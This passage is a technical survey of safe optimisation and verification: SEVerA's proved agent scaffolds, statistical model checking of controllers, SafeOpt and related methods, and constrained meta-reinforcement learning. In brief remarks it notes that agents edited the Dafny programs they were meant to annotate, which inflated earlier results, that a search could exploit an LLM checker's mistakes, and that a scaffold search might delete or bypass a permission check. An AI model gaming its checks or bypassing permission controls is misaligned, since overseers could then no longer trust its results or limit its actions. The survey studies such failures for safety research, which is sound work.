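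The verifier rejected another candidate, ax + b with a and b between 0 and 1, which breaks the bounds when a and b are both 0 but satisfies them when both are 1. Requiring a proof for all weights therefore also excludes some programs that training could have made compliant.

The proof covers changes to the weights only. If a search continues to edit the scaffold, it has to prove each new version.

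### SEVerA's results

The table shows the percentage of held-out tasks solved, with the violation rate in brackets. The third column gives results for the same search without the specification.

| Task | Strongest rival | No specification | SEVerA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny (program hints) | 86.9 (4.0) | 84.8 (5.1) | 97.0 (0) |
| DafnyBench (program hints) | 81.6 (8.2) | 79.2 (7.9) | 89.1 (0) |
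| Retail customer service | 42.2 (0) | 49.4 (10.3) | 53.6 (0) |
| Airline customer service | 39.4 (0) | 44.7 (25.5) | 52.6 (0) |
| GSM-Symbolic (maths word problems) | 44.7 (2.1) | Not reported | 66.0 (0) |

In the customer-service tasks, the agent handles requests with tool calls that must follow company policy. The competing method, Agent-C, checks every tool call as the agent runs. Neither it nor SEVerA had any violations, but SEVerA solved more tasks with the same small model, Qwen3-8B.

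On GSM-Symbolic, the specification requires only that the answer be a well-formed formula, not that it be correct. SEVerA scored 66.0% after fine-tuning on half of the questions and 53.2% without fine-tuning, both above the rival's 44.7%. The researchers did no training for the Dafny tasks, because they used a closed model, or for customer service, because training would have taken too much computation. Therefore, only GSM-Symbolic and curve fitting tested in practice whether compliance survives training.

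DafnyBench had about 700 programs left for testing, but the other test sets in the table had roughly 100 tasks or fewer. The airline set had 38 after removing the training tasks and the examples shown to the planner. A run of 38 tasks without a violation would show only that the violation rate is below about 8% at 95% confidence, so the claim of zero violations depends on the proof. The proof does not support the performance figures, and the airline result of 52.6% against 44.7% is a difference of 20 tasks solved instead of 17, which could easily be chance.

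SEVerA took 18.2 seconds per program on HumanEvalDafny, about twice as long as the model alone. In curve fitting, it found a verified formula for 33 of 35 problems and returned nothing for the other two.

### Statistical tests against a specification

A proof about a robot's controller would have to cover the robot's physics as well as the controller's code, which is rarely possible for complex robots. Statistical model checking is a weaker alternative that runs the controller in many simulated scenarios and calculates how confident one can be that the controller meets the specification. Two evolutionary methods, SNES and SMC-ES, build statistical model checking into the search. Both evolve the weights of a network with a fixed architecture.

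Belzner and Wirsing (2020), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, tested SNES in two simple simulations. In the first, an agent follows a randomly moving particle while limiting collisions. In the second, it crosses a five-by-five grid with a moving obstacle. The policies had to meet the collision limit, with 98% confidence, in at least 85% of episodes in the first simulation and 90% in the second.

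Each iteration of SNES creates 20 slightly altered copies of the policy and runs each for one episode. From the numbers of successes and violations, it calculates the probability c that the true success rate is high enough, treating all rates as equally likely beforehand. It then gives reward the weight

ρ = max(0, c − 0.98) / 0.02

and safety cost the weight 1 − ρ. Until confidence exceeds 98%, the search ignores reward and only tries to reduce violations.

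Belzner and Wirsing warn that these running estimates may be unreliable because they combine results from many versions of the policy, so they test fixed policies separately. Each test stops as soon as confidence reaches 98%. If the required success rate is 90%, this can happen after 37 straight successes. A policy just below 90% has about a 2% chance of succeeding 37 times in a row, and it can also pass later, so its total chance of wrongly passing is higher than the 2% that the stated confidence suggests.

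SMC-ES, by Curcio and colleagues, has a much stricter limit. Its test samples starting positions and disturbances from a simulator, and a scenario fails if the robot breaks a safety rule or scores below a stated minimum. The certificate gives 99% confidence that at most 1% of scenarios fail. The algorithm repeats the test after each attempt to fix the controller, which would normally raise the chance of a false pass. The effect is small here because the certified controllers passed more than 1,000 scenarios in a row, which a controller that failed in 1% of scenarios would do in about one in 23,000 tests.

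Curcio and colleagues applied the safety part of this test to 25 published controllers for four simulated robots, and only 6 passed. Their own method needs far more computation than ordinary reinforcement learning. The humanoid controller took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, while the standard methods they list took 5 to 20 hours on one graphics processor.

The certificate applies only to the simulator. The starting positions follow the simulator's default settings, and the tests include either no disturbances or random errors of about 1% in the sensors and motors. The certificate therefore provides no evidence about a robot with a worn joint or on a wet floor, and Curcio and colleagues leave tests on real hardware for later. It also applies to only one set of weights, so further training requires a new test.

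The framework used in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) makes part of the environment model explicit by returning, along with the policy, a region of starting conditions in which the guarantee holds. But the guarantee assumes that starting conditions are spread evenly across the region. If the failures all lie in one small corner and the robot usually starts there, it will usually fail.

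### What the guarantees assume

A proof is useful only if the specification captures what people want. Some requirements are easy to specify. For the agent that deletes files, one could require that

for every deletion of a file p, the user has earlier confirmed a list that contains p.

A program can check this from a reliable log, but someone still has to realise that overwriting a file with nothing amounts to deleting it, and extend the rule to cover that.

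It is much harder to specify that the agent must not mislead the user when it asks for confirmation. Whether a message is misleading depends on what the user knows and expects, and nobody has a formula for that. A designer could use a language model to check each message, but the proof would then show only that the model approved every message, and the search could exploit the model's mistakes.

The checkers must also be correct. According to Banerjee and colleagues, earlier checkers that compared Dafny programs as text missed some changes that agents had made, which inflated the reported results. SEVerA compares the programs' syntax instead. It also relies without proof on the contracts of library functions, the translation from Dafny to Python, and mathematical axioms supplied by the user. Under one axiom, as printed, raising a number no greater than 1 to a larger exponent never gives a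 larger result. This is false for negative numbers, since (−2)² = 4 but (−2)¹ = −2. A verifier can prove false claims from a false axiom, though this error doesn't affect the curve-fitting program, which handles negative inputs separately.

A fallback can meet the specification and still be unacceptable. Returning a Dafny program unchanged does no harm, but it solves the task only if the program already verifies without new hints, as 5.1% of the programs in HumanEvalDafny and 29.3% of those in DafnyBench did. In the airline tests, the fallback supplied the final output in 21.6% of cases, and fallbacks alone solved only 5.4% of tasks. An agent can follow every policy and still strand a customer by failing to rebook a flight in time. A drone in flight may have no safe default action.

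The specification also depends on a model of the environment. The airline checker uses the record of earlier tool calls to determine whether a refund is allowed. If the booking database lists the wrong fare, the agent can follow the policy exactly and still refund the wrong amount. The proof covers only the policy as written, so changing who may authorise a refund requires a new specification and proof.

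### Effects on task performance

Adding a specification raised the share of tasks solved by 4 to 12 percentage points in the four SEVerA comparisons with and without one, even though a specification removes options. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this mainly to the smaller search space. A search that can't use shortcuts, such as editing the program it should annotate, has to find better strategies. On the Dafny tasks, the agents it produced had separate model calls for separate problems, including one for accidental edits and another for failed proofs.

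The specification also gave the search more information, which may explain much of the gain. On HumanEvalDafny, the score fell from 97.0% to 88.8% when guarded calls were retried without the list of broken conditions. That drop is about two-thirds of the 12-point gain from adding the specification. A search that used penalties or feasibility rules could provide the same feedback without proving anything.

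The gain also depends on what the specification forbids. Altering a Dafny program never counted as solving the task, so forbidding it removed no useful strategy. In the robot experiments of Curcio and colleagues, the reward favoured speed, and the humanoid's certified minimum score was 12,240 without a speed limit but 6,288 in a version of the task with one. A specification is therefore likely to help when violations are shortcuts that don't solve the task, and to lower performance when the forbidden behaviour is an effective way to solve it.

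## Limiting unsafe trials while the search runs

A proof can exclude an unsafe design before anyone runs it. Without one, a search usually identifies unsafe candidates by running them. In a sandbox, where the candidate can't affect anything real, such a trial uses only computation. A scaffold that deletes every file on a disposable copy of a disk does no damage, and its failure can still guide the search. On a real robot or a patient, the trial itself can do harm. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of electrical stimulation of an injured spinal cord, where a bad choice of electrodes can cause pain and hinder recovery.

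### The safe optimisation problem

Safe optimisation tries to find a good design while avoiding unsafe trials along the way. In simplified form, the problem is:

maximise f(x), subject to s(x) ≥ h for every design x that the search tries.

Here f is the fitness, s is a safety score (higher is safer), and h is the threshold. The constraint applies to every trial, not just to the returned design, so discarding an unsafe candidate after its trial does not satisfy it.

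The value of the function s for a design can be found only by running a trial. If s were known, the search could check each design in advance, as *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) points out. Because s is unknown, the search needs at least one design already known to be safe, called a safe seed. *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2022) adds a safety budget, which is the number of unsafe evaluations allowed before the search must stop.

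How many unsafe trials to allow depends on the harm they could do. Uchida, Hamano and colleagues (2024), in *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization*, note that medical applications usually allow no unsafe evaluations, while a robotics laboratory might allow one for each spare robot. If a crash only wastes an experiment, a method that accepts a few crashes can try riskier designs and may find a better one.

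Violation rate is a poor safety score here because a search can measure it only by causing violations. A better score can indicate danger before a violation occurs, such as how close a drone came to a wall.

### Violation avoidance

The simplest method, violation avoidance, dates from 2009 and works with any evolutionary algorithm. Before trying a new offspring, the search finds the most similar design among those it has already evaluated. If that design was unsafe, the search discards the offspring and generates another.

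Violation avoidance cannot prevent the first violation. The search starts with only safe seeds, so the nearest evaluated design is always safe, and the rule rejects nothing until an unsafe design has been evaluated. With a budget of zero, the run ends at that point, so the rule can help only when the budget allows some failures. The rule also does not account for how far away the nearest design is or how narrowly that design met the threshold.

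### SafeOpt

Sui and colleagues' SafeOpt algorithm starts from the safe seeds and expands outward. It uses the results so far to fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts each design's score with a margin of uncertainty. In the original version, a single score measures both fitness and safety, so the algorithm looks for the highest score without trying any design below the threshold.

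SafeOpt also needs a Lipschitz constant L, which is a limit on how much the score can change per unit of distance between designs. If l(x) is the lower confidence bound on the score of a safe design x, SafeOpt certifies another design x′ when

l(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between them. Suppose the lower bound is 0.8, L is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.6. The score can fall by at most 0.2 before it reaches the threshold, so every design within a distance of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 is certified. The search might then try a design at distance 0.4 and find that its lower bound is 0.7. That design certifies others within a further 0.2, so the safe region can now extend 0.6 from the starting point.

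SafeOpt narrows the certified designs to those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe region, then tries the one with the most uncertain score. Sui and colleagues proved that, with a probability the user chooses, every trial is safe and the search eventually comes close to the best design it can safely reach.

In another test, using data from 351 spinal stimulations of injured rats, SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable region, while a standard search without the safety rule soon chose unsafe settings.

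#### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee may not hold if L is set too low. If the score in the example could change by 1 per unit of distance instead of the assumed 0.5, a certified design at distance 0.4 might score only 0.4, well below the threshold.

The confidence bounds can also be wrong. In theory, their width depends on an upper limit on the unknown function's complexity, but users rarely know that limit. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found that every implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb instead, such as two standard deviations. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one test function, and 2,862 runs included an unsafe evaluation. They had set the Lipschitz constant 10% above the steepest slope they measured, so it did not cause the failures.

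Their alternative, LoSBO, bases safety only on L and a known limit on measurement noise. For example, if a design measures 0.85 and the noise can't exceed 0.05, its true score is at least 0.8. The Gaussian process still helps choose the next trial, but an error in it can no longer make a trial unsafe.

LoSBO still needs a correct value of L. Fiedler and colleagues argue that L should not be estimated from trials when no violation is acceptable, because those trials would already have to be safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests getting L from physical knowledge or accurate simulations.

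SafeOpt can't cross an unsafe gap, even when its assumptions are correct. *BOATS* (2024) demonstrates this with a setting that is safe from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15. The best value is 14, but a search that starts in the lower range never reaches it.

*GoSafe* (2021) describes a way for robots to search beyond the region of parameters known to be safe. The robot first explores around the known safe parameters, then tries parameters from elsewhere and interrupts an experiment if it becomes dangerous. This requires a backup controller that can take over in time, so the method doesn't suit trials that can't be interrupted, such as giving a patient a dose of a drug.

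### The 2022 benchmark

Kim and colleagues were the first to compare evolutionary methods with the SafeOpt family. They used two test functions of two variables, one with a single peak and one with four. Each run had 100 evaluations, and they repeated each setting 20 times.

One study tested an evolutionary algorithm with and without violation avoidance, and four methods based on Gaussian processes. The four were SafeOpt, a simpler variant called Safe-UCB, and a modified version of each that uses only the model's lower bound, without the Lipschitz constant L.

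Starting with ten safe seeds instead of two helped the searches improve faster. It reduced unsafe evaluations for most of the Gaussian-process methods, whose models had more data, but increased them for the evolutionary methods. The evolutionary population size equaled the number of seeds, so the larger population may have caused the increase.

The location of the seeds mattered more on the function with four peaks. When every seed was on one isolated peak, no method found the highest peak. When the seeds were split between two of the lower peaks, the evolutionary methods often found better optima than the Gaussian-process methods, but generally made more unsafe evaluations. Among the Gaussian-process methods, only modified Safe-UCB also made many unsafe evaluations.

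This result probably overstates how well evolution works, because few real design problems let crossover find the best region so easily. The two groups of seeds were near (−2.9, 2.7) and (2.7, −2.9), and the highest peak is at (−2.9, −2.9). Crossover can jump straight to that peak's region by taking the first coordinate from one parent and the second from the other.

Raising the safety threshold from the 65th to the 75th percentile of scores left unsafe regions between all four peaks. The evolutionary methods still did better than at the lower threshold and made fewer unsafe evaluations. Kim and colleagues suggest that the stricter threshold gave these methods better seeds.

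SafeOpt and Safe-UCB barely improved on their seeds on this function. Kim and colleagues had set L to the steepest slope anywhere in the search space. Along one coordinate, the slope reaches about 170 at the edge but stays below 20 between the peaks. The certified distances were therefore less than an eighth of what the slopes between the peaks would have allowed.

With a safety budget of zero, violation avoidance did far worse on the four-peak function because its first failure came early. The modified Gaussian-process methods did best on that function, while only SafeOpt and Safe-UCB converged efficiently on the single peak. Kim and colleagues conclude that evolutionary algorithms aren't safe optimisers in general but could become safe with better screening of offspring.

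### Safe CMA-ES

Uchida and colleagues added such screening to CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws each generation from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts it towards the best designs. Their version, safe CMA-ES, works like this:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the safety scores from the last five generations.
2. Use the steepest slope in the model's predictions as an estimate of L. Raise the estimate if there is little data or if recent designs were unsafe.
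3. Use L to draw a safe region around the evaluated safe designs.
4. Generate new designs, and move any that fall outside this region to its nearest point before trying them.

The evaluation of safe CMA-ES used 50 trials on each of four test functions, with 5 and 20 variables. In the first experiment, half of the search space was unsafe. With 5 variables, safe CMA-ES made no unsafe evaluations in more than 75% of trials. With 20 variables, it made some on two of the functions early in the search, when the model had little data. The violation avoidance method made about as many unsafe evaluations as CMA-ES with no protection.

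The second experiment allowed up to 200,000 evaluations per run. Safe CMA-ES had a median of zero unsafe evaluations on every problem, while the other methods continued to make unsafe evaluations. Safe CMA-ES was generally slower, and on one problem it needed almost twice as many evaluations.

These results suggest that the unsafe evaluations in the 2022 benchmark aren't inherent to evolutionary search. But up to a quarter of trials still included an unsafe evaluation, which would be far too many for a medical application. Safe CMA-ES also estimates L from its own trials, which Fiedler and colleagues advise against when the limit is strict. Its tests had no measurement noise, so L was easier to estimate than it would be on a robot.

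### From numbers to architectures

All these methods need a way to measure the distance between designs. Two settings of a robot's controller might differ by 0.1, but the difference between a network with an extra pooling layer and one with an extra connection has no obvious numerical value.

*Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (Uchida, Hamano and colleagues, 2026) presents safe ASNG, which searches over strings of zeros and ones. This is a step towards searching over architectures, because such a string could record whether each possible connection in a network is present. The distance between two strings is the number of bits that differ. If flipping one bit can lower the safety score by at most 1 and a string scores 3 above the threshold, any string within three flips is safe.

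In tests on strings of 10 to 50 bits, safe ASNG typically made no unsafe evaluations when safety and performance went together. When they conflicted, it usually found the best safe string, while the comparison methods used up their allowance of 100 unsafe evaluations.

The safety rule in these tests counted only the 1s in part of the string, so each flip changed the score by 0 or 1 and the effects added up. Changes to a network are unlikely to have such regular effects. Safe ASNG also has a fallback that would be dangerous in real trials. If its estimate of L implies that no neighbouring string is safe, it lowers the estimate so that the search can continue. If a violation could injure someone, the search should stop instead.

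#### Measuring the distance between designs

Researchers have proposed several measures of distance between architectures, mostly to predict accuracy. The simplest counts the edits needed to turn one network into another. In *LISSNAS*, Gopal, Sridhar and colleagues (2023) used this count, treating every edit as equally important, and found that the correlation between two networks' accuracies falls below 0.3 by the time they are a third of the maximum distance apart. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) reports that even networks one edit apart are much more alike in some search spaces than in others.

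*Neural Architecture Search with Bayesian Optimisation and Optimal Transport* (Kandasamy, Neiswanger and colleagues, 2018) compares two networks by matching their layers and adding up the differences. In its example, matching a 3×3 convolution to a 5×5 one adds a penalty of 0.2 per unit of computation, and leaving a layer unmatched adds a penalty of 1. People set these penalties by intuition. *Multi-Task Neural Architecture Search Using Architecture Embedding and Transfer Rank* (2025) instead turns each architecture into a list of 256 numbers and compares the lists.

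A distance that predicts accuracy may still predict safety poorly. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) tested all 6,466 distinct architectures in a standard benchmark and found that robustness to attacks and image corruption was highly sensitive to the design. Even a distance that correlates with safety isn't enough for SafeOpt, because L has to bound the effect of the worst edit, and a single exception can cause an unsafe trial.

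Suppose a scaffold's safety score runs from 0 to 1, and deleting the line that calls the permission check lowers it from 1 to 0. L is then at least 1 per edit. If the safety threshold is above zero, SafeOpt can't certify any neighbour, even of a scaffold with a perfect score, so it never leaves its seeds. Preventing the search from editing or bypassing the permission check would help, because L would then have to cover only the remaining edits.

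Safe designs may also be separated from one another by unsafe ones. For example, if a search replaces a permission check with a better one by deleting the old check first, it passes through a scaffold with no check. Adding the new check first avoids this if the two can work together, but a search that changes one thing at a time may not find that route.

### Mutations scaled to their effect on outputs

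Another approach is to measure how much a mutation changes a network's behaviour, instead of how much it changes the design. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients*, developed this for evolving a network's weights while its architecture stays fixed. They record the inputs that a parent network received during its evaluation. For a change δ to its weights w, they define

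divergence = (1/I) Σᵢ ‖N(xᵢ; w) − N(xᵢ; w + δ)‖²,

where N is the network's output and x₁ to x_I are the recorded inputs. One version of the method picks a random direction for δ and adjusts its size until the divergence reaches a chosen value. Another estimates how sensitive the outputs are to each weight and divides that weight's change by its sensitivity. A weight with ten times the influence then gets a tenth of the change. Neither version needs extra trials in the environment.

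On a memory task, ordinary mutation succeeded in 17 of 20 runs, while the versions that used sensitivity succeeded in all 20 and were faster. One of them also worked better than ordinary mutation in networks with up to 101 layers or about a million weights.

"Safe" here means only that a mutation is unlikely to destroy what the network can already do, so the offspring of a dangerous parent will probably be dangerous too. If the recorded inputs contain no emergencies, a mutation could also change how the network responds to one without raising the divergence.

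Network morphisms apply a similar idea to architectures. They change the structure but at first leave every output the same, for example by splitting one channel into two identical ones (*Learning Morphisms with Gauss-Newton Approximation for Growing Networks*, 2024). Once training changes the weights, the two channels can differ and the outputs are no longer guaranteed to stay the same. According to *Efficient Evaluation Methods for Neural Architecture Search* (2023), morphisms generally can't shrink a network or change the type of an existing operation, and they can trap the search near its starting point.

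A search could still use divergence to screen other architectural changes, because networks with different layers can be compared by their outputs on the same inputs. It could run each offspring on the parent's recorded inputs and reject any that respond very differently before trying them on a robot. This would catch many drastic changes, but a small difference in steering can take a robot into situations that the parent network never encountered.

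For now, it seems better to search over architectures in a sandbox or simulator and use safe optimisation only to adjust a few numerical settings of the chosen design on real hardware. Distances between such settings are well defined, and researchers have already used LoSBO to tune a car's steering controller. The chosen design can serve as a seed only if it is also safe on the hardware, so its first real trial needs separate protection, such as a tether or a person ready to cut the power.

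## Meta-learning under constraints that must hold on new tasks

Safe optimisation starts from a design known to be safe in the environment where the trials take place. Meta-learning tries to reduce the number of trials needed on a new task by learning from many earlier ones, usually in simulation. For example, a robot might practise on a hundred simulated floors so that it needs only a few attempts on a real one. A constraint that held on the practice tasks may not hold on the new one, especially while the robot is still adapting. Most of the research concerns policies, the rules an agent uses to choose its actions, rather than architectures.

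### Constrained Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process describes an agent that acts in steps. At each step, the agent observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The probability of each next state depends only on s and a. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s, a), such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and a limit d. The problem is to find a policy π that will

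maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

The first sum is the return and the second is the total cost of an episode. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight.

This constraint limits average harm, so individual episodes can still exceed the limit. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, compared two methods on a simulated running robot with a hidden speed limit. Their new method, A-Lag, had a lower average cost than the older one but exceeded its cost budget more often, in 15.8% of episodes compared with 12.3%.

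In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) argue that an agent can meet a limit on expected cost and still be unsafe in particular states. Their method estimates the probability that the agent will stay safe, given what it has learned about the task so far, and switches to a backup policy when that probability is too low. The method had almost no violations in two simulated tests, while a standard method based on expected cost reduced them but didn't bring them close to zero.

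### Three promises about new tasks

Suppose tasks come from some distribution, and write τ for one task. Let π(τ, k) be the policy after k steps of adaptation to τ, with K steps in all, and let C(τ, π) be the expected cost of a policy on that task. A claim that a meta-learned system is safe on new tasks could mean any of these:

- **Safe on average over tasks:** the average of C(τ, π(τ, K)) over tasks is at most d.
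- **Safe on each task after adaptation:** C(τ, π(τ, K)) ≤ d(τ) for every task τ.
- **Safe at every step of adaptation:** C(τ, π(τ, k)) ≤ d(τ) for every task τ and every k from 0 to K.

A system with a violation rate of 1% on nine tasks and 40% on a tenth averages 4.9%, so it meets a 5% limit on average. Requiring safety on each task excludes this system but would still allow one that does harm while it adapts. Only a guarantee that covers every step rules out such harm.

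Early guarantees were of the weaker kinds. *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding and colleagues, 2023) proved the first bounds on constraint violations in this setting. The bounds are averages over tasks, and they improve as the tasks become more similar. *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming* (Cho and Sun, 2023) constrained the policy updates on each task, which guarantees a safe policy after adaptation but not safe exploration during it. *Constrained Meta Agnostic Reinforcement* (2024) adds constraints to both the inner and the outer loop of MAML, a method that learns a starting point for training.

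Other researchers transferred knowledge about danger instead of a whole policy. *MESA* (2021) describes a model that learns to predict risk from recorded data, then uses a small dataset to adapt to a new environment before the agent starts learning there. *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, by Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues, uses data from earlier tasks to learn the prior, which is the set of assumptions that the statistical model in a method like SafeOpt starts with before any trials. A badly chosen prior can cause the method to classify unsafe settings as safe.

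Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, aimed to keep policies safe at every step. They meta-train a starting policy to maximise the average return of its adapted versions, while keeping its own cost on each task τ at or below d(τ) + δ, where d(τ) is the task's cost limit and δ is an allowed excess. Each adaptation step then favours actions that raise the return and penalises actions that raise the cost. With δ = 0, every adapted policy is safe, but its return is guaranteed only relative to the best policy under a stricter limit. A larger δ allows a guarantee relative to the best policy under the actual limit, but adapted policies may then exceed that limit by a bounded amount.

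### Why a constraint can break during adaptation

The outer loop tests adaptation only on the tasks it samples, and the same action may have different consequences on a new task. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated diabetes patients. The resulting policies didn't adapt, and those that met the constraints on the training patients often broke safety requirements on new patients, who differed in traits the agent couldn't observe, such as insulin sensitivity. A filter that predicted each patient's blood sugar and discouraged dangerous actions increased the time in the healthy range by 13–14% for the stronger algorithms.

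Adaptation can make constraint violations worse because it optimizes for the new task's reward. In one test by Li and colleagues, a robot has to match a target speed between 0 and 3 without exceeding 1.5. Learning to match a target of 1 keeps the robot within the limit, but the same learning process pushes it over the limit when the target is 2.5. A penalty weight that works well on average will probably be too low for the fast tasks.

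The inner loop also has little data, so an unsafe update can look harmless by luck.

When the cost function changes, the agent may also not know what is dangerous. Xu and Zhu allow each task its own costs and limits, but Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) write in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* that Xu and Zhu's guarantee assumes the test task is known. An agent that isn't told the new costs may have to discover them by incurring some. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025) test an agent on a 9×9 grid with 25 hidden obstacles, each of which costs 1 when the agent steps on it. Most obstacles were near the centre in training but near the edge in testing, so avoiding the centre could lead the agent to where most obstacles now are.

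Moeini and colleagues' method, SCARED, keeps the network's weights fixed and adapts by taking the record of earlier episodes as input. During training it penalises only episodes that exceed the budget, and the worst episode determines how much the multiplier changes. Nearly all its test episodes stayed within the budget. Xu and Zhu's method, run as a comparison, didn't reduce violations on robots with unfamiliar speed limits, even though it has a proof of safety at every step. The proof requires a starting policy that is safe on every task, and training may not have produced one.

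Two later methods keep adjusting for cost on the new task but don't guarantee that every episode is safe. Kwon and colleagues' A-Lag raises a multiplier after each test episode that exceeds the budget. The multiplier starts at zero on every new task, so it has no effect in the first episode. The method in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares each action's predicted cost with the remaining budget. But its formal constraint applies to the average over all test episodes, so low-cost later episodes can offset a high-cost first one.

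### Mixing a known policy with an untested one

One cautious way to adapt is to use a new policy only some of the time. Suppose an agent has a policy known to cost 0.02 per episode on the new task, and a more capable, untested one that costs at most 0.10. The limit is 0.05. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one of the two and follows it to the end. If it draws the untested policy with probability α, the expected cost is within the limit when

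0.10α + 0.02(1 − α) ≤ 0.05, so α ≤ 0.03 / 0.08 = 0.375.

The agent may therefore draw the untested policy in at most 37.5% of episodes. If trials then show that the policy's cost is at most 0.06, the share can rise to 75%, and if they show that it is at most 0.05, the share can rise to 100%. If an episode's cost is 1 when it contains a violation and 0 otherwise, 59 episodes of the untested policy without a violation would support a bound of 0.05 at 95% confidence. At a share of 37.5%, collecting those 59 takes about 157 episodes in total.

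The risk is uneven across episodes, which the average does not show. A patient treated in an episode that uses the untested policy faces an expected cost of up to 0.10, twice the limit. That may be acceptable for a robot that sometimes drops parcels but would be hard to justify in medicine.

### Ni and Kamgarpour's guarantee

Ni and Kamgarpour turned this kind of mixing into an algorithm with a proof. The training phase takes place in a simulator, where violations do no harm:

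1. Sample many tasks and keep a smaller set, chosen so that almost any new task is within a distance ε of one in the set. The distance between two tasks is the largest difference in their rewards, costs, starting states or next-state probabilities.
2. For each task in the set, learn a near-optimal policy and record its expected return and cost.
3. Learn one safe policy that meets the constraint on every task in the set with a margin of at least ξ.

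The test phase takes place on the real task:

1. Choose the candidate policy with the highest recorded return, but begin by running only the safe policy.
2. Compare the measured return and cost with the values that the training records predict.
3. If the gap is too large to be explained by chance and small training errors, discard the candidate, go back to the safe policy and choose the next candidate.
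4. If the predictions still fit after enough episodes, draw the candidate more often and test the new mixture.

At first, the algorithm assumes that the candidate is as bad as the range of possible costs allows. Ignoring training errors, its first share is

α = v / (v + 2/(1 − γ)),

where v is the safe policy's recorded margin. With γ = 0.9 and v = 1, the agent draws the candidate in only one episode in 21. The safe policy's share then shrinks exponentially until the agent uses the candidate almost every time.

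#### Assumptions and number of samples

The agent doesn't know which task it faces, but the task must come from the same distribution as the training tasks. There must also be a single policy that is safe on all of them, which is plausible for a robot that can always move slowly. No such policy exists for drug dosing if the only doses that are safe for some patients harm others.

Under these assumptions, every policy the agent runs meets the constraint, and the final one is near-optimal, with probability at least

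1 − 26δ − 9δ ln N.

N is the smallest number of tasks needed for at least one to be within ε of a new task with probability 1 − δ. If N is 100 and δ is 0.001, the guarantee holds with about 93% probability. With that δ, the training algorithm starts by sampling about 48 million tasks. The constants in the proof are probably much more conservative than a practical system would need.

Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of samples required from the new task is

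N / (ξ² ε² (1 − γ)⁵),

where ε is now the allowed shortfall in return and N is counted at a finer distance that depends on ξ, ε and γ. Halving the safety margin ξ therefore at least quadruples the number of samples. The best comparable method without a training phase has the square of the number of states times the number of actions in place of N, which is 9,604 for a grid of 49 cells with four actions, and an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ). Training helps most when tasks cluster around a typical case. If they vary evenly in many independent ways, N grows exponentially with the number of ways, and training offers little benefit.

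Ni and Kamgarpour also prove a matching lower bound by constructing a family of tasks on which any algorithm needs this many samples, up to logarithmic factors, to return a safe and near-optimal policy. The bound applies even to algorithms that are allowed to break the constraint while they learn. So in the worst case, staying safe during adaptation seems to require little extra data.

#### The gridworld experiment

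The experiment is much simpler than the theory. An agent crosses a 7×7 grid to reach a goal while avoiding cells that cost 10 to enter, with a limit of 1.5 on expected discounted cost. Tasks differ only in how often the agent moves in a random direction, a noise level drawn from a bell-shaped distribution around 0.3, cut off at 0 and 0.5. The best route passes between the costly cells when there is little noise and follows the edge of the grid when there is more.

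Ni and Kamgarpour used ten test tasks to compare their algorithm with Xu and Zhu's method and two methods with no training phase. All four began with the same safe policy and stayed safe. The new algorithm lost about half as much reward during adaptation as the best of the others. Because there were only ten test tasks, the safety claim depends on the proof.

Finding a safe policy was also unusually easy here because the tasks had a known worst case, which few real sets of tasks have. A policy that is safe at a noise level of 0.5 is safe at every lower level, so the researchers only had to solve the noisiest task.

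### When the new task lies outside the training set

In the mixing example, the bound of 0.10 would normally come from the training tasks. Suppose the new task is unlike any of them, and the untested policy costs 0.30 there. Drawing it 37.5% of the time gives an expected cost of

0.375 × 0.30 + 0.625 × 0.02 = 0.125,

which is 2.5 times the limit. The agent may not notice quickly. With one unit of cost per violation, 20 episodes have about a 27% chance of showing at most one violation, which is the average number for a mixture exactly at the limit.

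Ni and Kamgarpour protect against this mistake by initially assuming the worst possible cost. If an episode's cost can be at most 1, the untested policy's first share of the mixture is 0.03 / 0.98, or about 3.1%. Even if that policy's cost is 0.30, the mixture's cost is then only about 0.029. In their proof, later increases in the share also depend on costs measured on the new task, so a wrong record for a candidate doesn't by itself make the mixture unsafe.

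The safe policy is a weaker point than the untested one. If its constraint value is 0.06 on the new task instead of 0.02, the agent breaks the limit even if it never draws the untested policy. Only the assumption about the task distribution rules this out before the first episode, and Ni and Kamgarpour leave tasks from a different distribution to future work. The safe policy, like the safe seed in SafeOpt, needs separate protection when it first runs on an unfamiliar task.

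### From policies to architectures

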